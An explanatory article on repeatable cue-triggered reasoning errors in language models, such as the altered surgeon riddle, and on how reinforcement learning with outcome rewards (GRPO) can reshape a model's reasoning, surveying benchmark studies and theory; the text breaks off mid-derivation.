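# Repairing systematic shortcut errors in language models by reinforcement learning on their reasoning

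## What a short-circuit error is

Large language models are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time, following patterns learned from an enormous body of earlier writing. A model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer to the same kind of question because the question resembles a well-known one and the model gives the well-known answer. Developers can try to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a question, the attempts are scored, and training makes the good ones more likely. Afterwards, the model may use facts that it used to skip, or it may only have learned better answers to the questions that exposed the mistake, and it takes some care to tell which has happened.

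A riddle from the 1970s shows the mistake clearly. A boy and his father are in a car accident, and when the boy arrives at the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle works because many people picture a surgeon as a man. In July 2025, Shelly Soffer and three colleagues published tests with an altered version, which states that the surgeon is the boy's father and so leaves nothing to solve. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the boy's mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system behind the study.

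One version of the riddle makes the altered fact very hard to miss. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he can't operate on his son, and the model is asked how this is possible. In a conversation shared by a user, the chatbot of the French developer Mistral AI answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother and added a remark about gender bias. The programmer Simon Willison put the same question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and posted the transcript as simonw (2025). The model's likeliest explanation was that the boy has two fathers, the other one being "the man who died in the crash". The prompt doesn't mention a crash, which is a detail from the original riddle.

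A short-circuit error is a repeatable wrong answer that a language model gives when a familiar cue in the prompt triggers the answer and the model does not use a decisive fact in the question. In the surgeon riddle, the cue is the wording and the decisive fact is that the surgeon is the father. A claim that most people favour some answer can also be a cue. "Short-circuit error" is a working label; the research papers use the terms "shortcut reasoning", "heuristic override", "recitation" or "phantom recall".

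Many wrong answers are not short-circuit errors. A random slip doesn't favor a particular wrong answer and mostly goes away on the next attempt, so a single wrong answer proves little. Soffer and her colleagues ran each question 10 times on seven models in their paper in Mind Matters (2025). A short-circuit error doesn't have to appear every time, so a model that answered "mother" seven times out of ten would have the error. Missing knowledge is also a different problem, because a model that lacks the knowledge a question needs will fail however the question is worded, whereas a short-circuit error should disappear when the same problem is set in an unfamiliar story.

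Other problems are too long. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had models count how often certain words occur in a passage. With one word to count, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved every task within five tries. With six words to count at once in the longer passages, it solved 30%. No cue misled the model here; it had too much to keep track of.

Many current models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning path, before they answer. Companies market models that produce a lot of it as "thinking" or "reasoning" models. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the early steps matter a good deal. On the altered riddle, "mother" would be a strange answer after a chain of thought that starts from the fact that the surgeon is the father, but it follows naturally from one that starts by identifying a classic riddle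 about gender bias.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses written by people or other models. It adjusts the model until the model assigns those responses a high probability. The model doesn't generate its own responses during this training, so there are none to score.

An outcome reward, by contrast, scores the model's own attempts. The model writes a complete response, called a rollout, which includes both its reasoning and its answer. The score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training still changes the reasoning, because some reasoning paths lead to correct answers more often than others.

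### Testing for the error with altered puzzles

Researchers usually look for short-circuit errors by taking a question that models answer well and changing the fact that determines its answer. Malek and colleagues did this to 97 well-known puzzles, making each one trivial with as small an edit as they could, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. If the 13 is changed to 15, the answer is obviously yes, since the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

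Human annotators graded the answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 79.4% of the original puzzles right and 17.5% of the trivial ones, and GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The reasoning models of the time dropped less, but they also did worse on the trivial puzzles, which should have been easier. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.7% to 59.8%, and its successor o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. All of these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are now out of date.

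A drop of this kind doesn't yet establish a short circuit, because the models might have been bad at the trivial problems for some other reason. To check, Malek and colleagues took 64 of the items, kept the logic and changed the story. The chameleons became football fans, who on meeting a fan of a rival club both defect to the third club. Here are the percentages of correct answers on those 64 items for five of the models:

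| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model in the study did better with the new story. Since the logic was the same, the familiar wording must explain most of the difference, though perhaps not all, because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new stories and may have made some questions clearer by accident. GPT-4o gained 19 points but still missed nearly half of the problems, so a good part of its errors had a cause other than short circuits. o3 gained only about three questions, and even before the story changed, it scored no lower on these items than on the original puzzles.

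The written solutions show the error more clearly than the scores do. Annotators checked them for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle, and found some in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions and in 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution that matched the original's almost exactly. Other solutions reused material from the original but still reached the right answer, so an outcome reward would give them full marks. On the chameleon puzzle, for example, o1 set up the calculation from the famous proof, found that the contradiction no longer appeared, and concluded "yes" without making the simple observation that two equal groups can pair off.

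Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, ran a similar test with 25 classic puzzles and 149 handwritten variants that kept the kind of reasoning the same but changed the answer. They tested eleven models, of which the commercial ones were released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. The test also included five small open models; the strongest, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave 74 correct answers and the weakest, Mistral 7B, gave 33. These counts alone are weak evidence about short circuits, since a small model may simply be unable to solve the puzzles.

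Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add a breakdown of where the reasoning fails. They had GPT-4o classify each step in the open models' chains of thought. About half of the steps were sound, and between a quarter and a third drew a wrong conclusion. One of their categories is the cascading error, in which an early wrong conclusion becomes the premise of later steps, so a chain can look sensible for most of its length and still fail. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, so the classification is rough.

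*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, and people, on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and still leaves on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 adults who took the test on paper showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their failures on altered riddles, the models invented a trick.

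A side experiment provides the best evidence that familiarity causes the error. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorised a riddle more strongly, its odds of solving that riddle were higher (by a factor of 1.43), but its odds of solving the altered version were lower (by a factor of 0.76). General weakness can't easily explain this pattern, because a weak model should do worse on both versions.

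Two things limit the result. None of the nine models had its thinking mode on, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the models had hardly any room to reason. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all items right and its accuracy fell the least on the altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

These errors also occur outside riddles. Soffer and her colleagues took a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child, and changed it so that the parents had already agreed. Mount Sinai reports that many models still recommended overriding the refusal. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used clinical questions that break the usual patterns of medical text. It drew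 on the psychological Einstellung effect, the habit of using a familiar solution where it no longer fits. In one question the patient has no brain, but GPT-4o still took an abnormal brain-wave recording as a sign of possible bleeding inside the skull.

### When the question is at fault

One objection to these tests is that a question nearly identical to a famous riddle may be that riddle with a typo, in which case the usual answer is the helpful one.

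Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, most at primary-school level. In one original, two cars set out towards each other from cities 300 km apart, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. Over five attempts per problem, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the altered problems, while o1 averaged 86.1% and 29.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3% on the 32 problems that have no solution. A long chain of thought didn't help in this generation of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on the altered problems with it and 26.8% without it.

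Yan and colleagues then put an instruction before every problem, guaranteeing that the problem contained no mistakes and asking for an answer to its literal wording. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0% but DeepSeek-R1's only to 26.3%, and the average drop across all the models shrank from 52.0 points to 46.9. Correcting supposed typos therefore explains about a tenth of the drop, and rather more for some models. The test is imperfect because a model can also fail to follow the instruction, but it's hard to see how correcting supposed typos could account for most of the remaining drop.

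The complaint is much stronger against another famous result. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned a standard set of school arithmetic problems into templates to vary the names and numbers. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant clause containing a number. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models did far worse. Many readers took this as proof that language models match patterns and don't reason.

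*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a re-run from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where the original team worked, had not released its distracting clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, and these reproduced the original drop in accuracy at about the same size. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for GPT-4o, the model from the original paper. In one rejected clause, a review had reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. That plausibly changes the player's total, so a solver who takes it into account is not making a short-circuit error.

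The filter may also have removed some real errors. It rejected a clause about an item's sale price last month, which a careful reader would set aside, yet it kept one about days off in February because the question concerned a later period. A language model made these decisions, and one model may well label a clause ambiguous when the same clause misleads another model. But when Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop still vanished. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a separate statistical re-analysis of 20 open models, found that many of the drops in the original paper were weak and came partly from biases in the dataset, though it also found some specific failures. GSM-Symbolic is therefore poor evidence for short-circuit errors in current models.

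None of this undermines the altered surgeon riddle, because "the boy's father" cannot mean the boy's mother. Some of the riddles without tricks are less clear-cut. In one, a boat is filled with people, there is more than a single person on board, and the reader has to explain how that is possible. That wording could easily lead a reader to look for an answer beyond the obvious one. To account for this, Fascendini and colleagues accepted unusual answers that logically worked, and the gap remained.

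They also considered a subtler defence, that expecting a trick is rational when nearly every question in riddle form has one. They replied that the model still isn't checking whether this question needs a trick. That seems right as a matter of definition, since an expectation that is usually correct can still be wrong for a particular question. But the defence does affect how to correct the error, because a model that simply stopped expecting tricks would get the altered riddles right and start failing the genuine ones.

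### Elementary errors in late 2026

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, tests current models on questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that had spread on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They included a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam has 544 prompts, some with images, in families of four close variants.

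The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. The same five were consistently correct, across repeated attempts and related variants of a prompt, on an average of 85.8% of the prompt families. The best consistency score was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Lower-ranked models were much less consistent, and for one model the gap between getting a family right at least once and getting it right every time was 80 percentage points.

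This measures unreliability, which overlaps with short-circuit errors but isn't the same thing. A firmly fixed short circuit would make a model fail every attempt. None of the top five models failed every attempt across a whole family of questions, although one might still do so on a single variant within a family. Of the wrong answers, 73% were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and a model can make that kind of mistake without a misleading cue. The part of the exam closest to the surgeon riddle is a set of 52 text prompts whose instructions go against what a model would naturally write.

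Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on images. In the June riddle results, strong models with their thinking mode off still failed about half of the altered riddles. Short circuits in text therefore now seem to depend a good deal on what the model writes before it answers, although this comparison is loose because the models and the questions both differ. In early 2025, by contrast, a long chain of thought did not improve Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance on RoR-Bench.

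## How rewarding the final answer changes the reasoning

When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers can train a model on outcome rewards without anyone reading its reasoning. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for RLVR, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and used it to train a model on mathematics problems. GRPO scores each rollout against the model's other attempts at the same question, so it reinforces rollouts that do better than the model usually does.

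### One update, step by step

Take the altered surgeon riddle, in which the surgeon is the boy's father. A GRPO update on it has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts, say eight, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the rollouts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the rollout a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the rollout's advantage.
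4. Training raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Tokens are the small pieces, often whole words, in which a model writes.

For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$ rollouts whose rewards have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one of the eight rollouts says the surgeon is the father and the other seven say the mother. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.3307. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.3307, or about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125/0.3307, or about −0.38. The eight advantages always add up to zero.

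If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are correct, the rewards are equal and the formula would divide by zero. Standard GRPO then sets every advantage to zero, as *ExTra* (2026) notes, so the model learns nothing from the riddle.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
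| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, a simplification that Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) use in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. A rare success therefore gets a very large weight. But the group's total signal is strongest when half the rollouts are correct. In a group of eight, the absolute advantages sum to 8 with four correct rollouts and only 5.3 with one. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves more generally that the largest possible update grows with the spread of the rewards.

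Some developers throw out the groups in which every rollout got the same reward and train on the rest. This makes training more stable, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it takes a lot of computation, since the model has to write all the rollouts before anyone can tell which groups are useless.

The full quantity that GRPO maximises has two more parts, a limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was when training started. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

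$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the group, and then over the questions. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to the token, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the rollout. $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio limited to a narrow band around 1. Because GRPO takes the smaller of the two products, pushing the ratio further outside the band never increases the contribution. $D_{i,t}$, an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model at that token, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question.

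The penalty protects the model's other abilities, but it also works against correcting a short-circuit error, because the reference model makes that error. When all eight rollouts on a riddle fail, the penalty is the only part of the update left, and it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. Some recent variants of GRPO drop the penalty.

### From the answer back to the steps

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this formally and calls it a failure of credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserve credit for a result. If the one correct rollout on the surgeon riddle begins "Okay, let me see", those words get the same +2.65 advantage as the sentence that identifies the surgeon.

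The crucial sentence stands out only by comparison with the other rollouts. Training makes a phrase like "Okay, let me see" more likely when it appears in a right rollout, but the phrase probably appears in wrong rollouts too, and there training makes it less likely. Over many groups, these changes roughly cancel for words that are equally common in right and wrong rollouts, while steps that are more common in right rollouts become more likely.

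Suppose two of the eight rollouts open with "The surgeon is the boy's father", and one ends correctly while the other reverts to "mother". The opening gets +2.65 from the first rollout and −0.38 from the second, a total of +2.27. The other six open with "This is a classic riddle" and all fail, so that opening gets six times −0.38, or −2.27. Training therefore favours the first opening over the second, even though only the final answers were scored.

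Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a process reward in which each shared opening is worth the average reward of the rollouts that begin with it. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts contained shared openings. A few shared words were enough for a group to count, so the high count doesn't show that the rollouts shared much, but the shared portion grew during training.

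The hidden process reward can also make a correct rollout less likely. For example, four of the eight rollouts might be correct, including one that opens with "This is a classic riddle" and then corrects the mistake, while three of the incorrect rollouts open the same way. The opening then gets +1 once and −1 three times, so training makes both the opening and the whole rollout that recovered less likely. Sullivan and Koller see this as a flaw and correct for the number of rollouts that share an opening. For short-circuit errors, the effect may be welcome because it discourages openings that usually lead to the wrong answer.

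#### Why better reasoning earns more reward

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a condition under which all this improves the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning ends in a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the drift penalty). In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

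$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, its average advantage is positive and training makes it more common. The proof uses no other property of correct reasoning, so the same algebra works for any feature of a rollout. Wen and colleagues reuse it for long and short chains of thought.

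Rereading the question is such a feature. Suppose a model rereads the riddle in 10% of its rollouts, and answers correctly in 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 12.5%. The average advantage is about +2.04 for rollouts with rereading and about −0.23 for the others.

Those rates are invented, but there is some evidence that rereading helps real models. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found that three open reasoning models began 71% to 86% of their chains of thought on school arithmetic by restating the question. For one of these models, chains with a restatement were right 63.8% of the time and those without one 57.2%. This is weak evidence, because the questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. A second experiment gives better evidence. Hao and colleagues inserted a restatement into chains that had failed, which raised accuracy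 by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models, though not in a model without reasoning training. These were ordinary arithmetic problems. On an altered riddle, restating can only help if the model restates the version it was given and not the famous one.

The condition can also fail. Wen and colleagues concede that a bias from earlier training may happen to produce right answers, in which case reinforcement learning strengthens it. This is a serious problem for short-circuit errors because the familiar cue in the genuine surgeon riddle leads to the right answer. Training on many genuine riddles would therefore reinforce the habit that fails on the altered ones.

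Guessing also weakens the signal. If the riddle offered a choice between "mother" and "father", a model could ignore the text and still be right half the time, and rollouts that guessed correctly would earn the same advantage as those that reasoned carefully. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem also affects open-ended mathematics, since 56% of the problems in a common training set have answers of a short, guessable form. This seems overstated, because their own figures show that a random guess of the right form would succeed less than 5% of the time on nearly all of those problems. They propose giving every correct rollout the same weight, however rare it is. This helped a very small model most on multiple-choice tests, but a lucky guess still earns a positive score.

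Even successful training can leave flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics questions and had another language model judge the reasoning. The share of right answers with correct reasoning grew from the first steps of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the solutions. The outcome reward can then do little to correct these flaws, because when every rollout in a group reaches the right answer, all the advantages are zero and training doesn't favor the sound solutions over the flawed ones.

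A process reward could still tell them apart. *DeepSeekMath* tried one, with a learned model scoring each step, and got better results than with outcome rewards alone. But this approach requires building a reliable judge of steps.

### How rare careful reasoning becomes common

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) built a setting simple enough to measure this process exactly. Small models had to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. This is called the parity task because the answer depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Overlooking a single number can flip the answer, so a model that doesn't work through all of them can do no better than chance.

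A quarter of the training examples gave the answer at the end of a long chain of running products (the first number, the product of the first two, the product of the first three, and so on), and the rest gave only the answer. After ordinary training on almost 13 million of these examples, the models still scored about 50% when they always chose the most probable next token, and their outputs were short.

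The models had learned the long method, but when the researchers sampled outputs with some randomness, they used it only a quarter of the time. Those long chains reached the right answer. The other outputs were short guesses that were right half the time, so overall accuracy was 62.5%. When the researchers switched to GRPO with a reward for the final answer only, accuracy rose almost immediately to 100%, and the outputs grew from one step to fifty.

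The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simpler form of reinforcement learning, in which the model trains only on its own successful outputs. Long chains always succeed and short guesses succeed half the time, so each round of selection doubles the odds of a long chain. If the share of long chains is $p$, the next round has

$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A share of 25% becomes 40%, then 57%, then 73%. From a start of 5%, it takes four rounds to reach 46%.

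The models can start writing long chains by default before long chains are a majority. The first running product in a long chain is just the first number, and half of the short guesses also begin with that number. After writing it, the model continues with a long chain if long chains outnumber that half of the short guesses, which happens once the share of long chains passes one third. In the experiments, the switch came at about the same point.

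Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that this process succeeds, but for a simpler kind of model and with a reward that checks the whole reasoning chain when the output includes one. The evidence for GRPO with a reward based only on the final answer is experimental. In those experiments, when reinforcement learning started too early, outputs got longer but accuracy didn't always improve, presumably because the long chains weren't reliable yet.

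The pattern also appeared in less artificial tasks. Accuracy on five-digit multiplication rose from near zero to 100% after the switch. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on school arithmetic examples, only 5% of which included the reasoning. With GRPO, it quickly caught up with a model trained on examples that all included the reasoning.

The surgeon riddle should be easier than parity in one respect. A short guess at parity is right half the time and keeps earning some reward, while "mother" is never right on the altered riddle, so selection against it is stronger. But the riddle may also be harder, because the parity models had seen correct demonstrations of the exact task and no familiar cue drew them towards a particular wrong answer. If a model never notices the altered fact in any rollout, reinforcement learning has no correct reasoning to amplify.

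Length is also a poor measure of careful reading. In the parity task, the long chains were the correct ones by design, but on riddles a long chain of thought can follow the famous solution from start to finish. Wen and colleagues suspect that rewarding length when it merely correlates with success is one cause of "overthinking", in which models write far too much about simple questions.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

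Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model must write many rollouts. Supervised fine-tuning takes less, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes a known weakness. In training, the model continues text that is correct so far, whereas in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. An obvious remedy is to add mistakes to the training examples and teach the model to correct them.

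Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether training language models on inserted errors teaches them to correct their own. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, where it had worked. A model trained only on good driving drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera view during training and teaching the model to steer back.

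Wu and colleagues used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They left 80% of the worked solutions untouched and planted one to four errors in each of the others. They followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step, so that the models wouldn't learn to make the mistake.

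Rewarding the final answer hardly helped. Accuracy on multiplication was less than 5 points higher than that of models trained only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, two models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off right after the first error and let the models continue. Some of the errors were planted. Others were made naturally by the models trained on clean solutions, and stood in for each model's own mistakes. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct the error, it repeated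 the same wrong step.

One possible explanation for the failure to transfer was that checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it. The Sudoku task tested this, because Sudoku moves are easy to check, and the method still failed to transfer. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to a mismatch between the planted errors and the natural ones. When they generated 10,000 planted errors for each natural one, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared verbatim among them, so the mismatch can't be in what the planted errors looked like.

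The difference must lie largely in where the errors occur. A planted error can land on a step that the model would have got right, so it conflicts with what the model would write there. Natural errors occur where the model tends to go wrong, and when it redoes the step, the same wrong result is still the most probable one, which would explain the repeated mistakes. This explanation also fits short-circuit errors well, because a model that wrote "mother" because of the riddle's wording still has that wording in its context when it checks.

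This is a good argument for training on a model's own mistakes, which GRPO does automatically because the current model generates every rollout. Wu and colleagues go further and say their results help explain why reinforcement learning has been uniquely effective at producing self-correction. But they didn't run any reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their experiments whether GRPO would have done better with the same small models on the same two tasks. They also didn't try supervised fine-tuning on corrections of natural errors, so we don't know whether the reward matters or only the source of the mistakes.

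*DeepSeekMath* compared two methods that both train a model on its own correct solutions. One sampled the solutions from the starting model, and the other kept sampling new ones as the model changed. They performed about equally well early in training, but the second was clearly better later, so fresh samples seem to matter. GRPO, which also makes wrong solutions less likely, outperformed both. However, it used a learned reward model in that comparison, so training against wrong solutions may not account for all of the improvement.

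There is also reason to doubt that reinforcement learning mainly improves self-correction. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models seldom change course mid-reasoning and that these changes don't reliably help, even when the model is uncertain. Prompting a model to reconsider worked better on mathematics, where it raised accuracy from 32% to 41%, though it turned 23,500 right answers into wrong ones while fixing about 50,600. On crosswords it made almost no difference. A model can also get the altered surgeon riddle right without correcting itself, if it starts from the fact that the surgeon is the father, and an outcome reward gives the same reward for that answer as for one reached through self-correction.

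## Which errors this training can reach

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when every rollout in the group is wrong. This happens more often when the correct path is rarer or the group is smaller.

Suppose each rollout follows a correct path with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ rollouts in a group miss it with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group contains at least one correct rollout with probability

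$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 16 rollouts, this is about 15%, so roughly six groups in seven teach the model nothing. Here is the same probability for other cases:

| Chance that one rollout is correct | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

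The more consistent an error is, the less often outcome rewards can act on it. On the altered surgeon riddle, a model that says "mother" seven times out of ten and is otherwise right is in the bottom row, where almost every group gives it something to learn from, while a model that says "mother" 99 times out of 100 is in the second row, where fewer do.

Training usually repeats each question several times, which gives the model more chances to find the correct path. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,500 mathematics problems in 20 passes, with 8 rollouts per problem in each pass, or 160 per problem in total. If $p$ stayed at 1% throughout, the model would still have a 20% chance of never finding the correct path for a given problem. If $p$ stayed at 0.1%, that chance would be 85%. GRPO gives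 a rare success a large weight, but this helps only once a success occurs.

### Why easy examples matter

A model can also get many answers right and still learn nothing, if those answers hardly depend on how it reasoned. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a small artificial task and also proves that easy examples solve the problem.

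In the task, the prompt lists the arrows of two separate chains in no particular order and then gives a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain containing that point. If the arrows are A→B, B→C, X→Y and Y→Z and the start is A, the answer is C. The model may write other points first, but the rollout ends as soon as it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one.

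Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, probably cannot do this reliably in one step when the chains are long. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of computation before each token, however long the chain is. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a one-step solution would let very shallow circuits (the class TC⁰) solve problems that complexity theorists believe need deeper ones (the class NC¹). If that belief is right, then for any number of layers there are chains on which one-step accuracy stays below 100% by a fixed margin. The same holds if the model writes any constant number of intermediate steps. But a model that can write as many steps as the chain needs can solve the task with a single layer, by following the arrows.

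A model can earn the reward by following the arrows, but a model that usually steps backwards and only sometimes forwards will also reach the right end eventually, after a very long walk. The reward doesn't depend on the walk's length, so it doesn't favour the direct route.

The results depend on how many training examples start near the end of a chain. Let each chain have $n$ points, and let $Q(i)$ be the probability that an example starts at the $i$-th point. The training data has $s$-simplicity mass $c$ if

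$$\sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1} Q(i) = c$$

A fraction $c$ of the examples start at most $s$ steps from the end. If chains have 12 points and starting points are spread evenly over the first 11, the 4-simplicity mass is 4/11, or about 36%.

By the positive theorem, if the mass $c$ is above zero for some fixed $s$, training makes every step a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Training time grows in proportion to $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, which is manageable even for long chains. The model then also succeeds from starting points farther from the end than any it trained on. The proof requires the other training examples to be hard, with none of medium difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this requirement is an artefact of their proof method, and training worked without it in their experiments.

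The negative theorem covers training data in which every example starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. For long chains, training on such data leaves the model almost unchanged effectively forever, because its distribution over rollouts stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original until time $\varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $n$.

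The sampling limit can't be the reason, because the proof uses exact average gradients, as if the model wrote unlimited rollouts. Nor is success rare. An untrained model sometimes jumps to the other chain or to a distant point, and after such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. If $h$ is the probability of at least one jump and $\bar{S}$ is the success rate without jumps, the overall success rate is

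$$S = (1-h)\,\bar{S} + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

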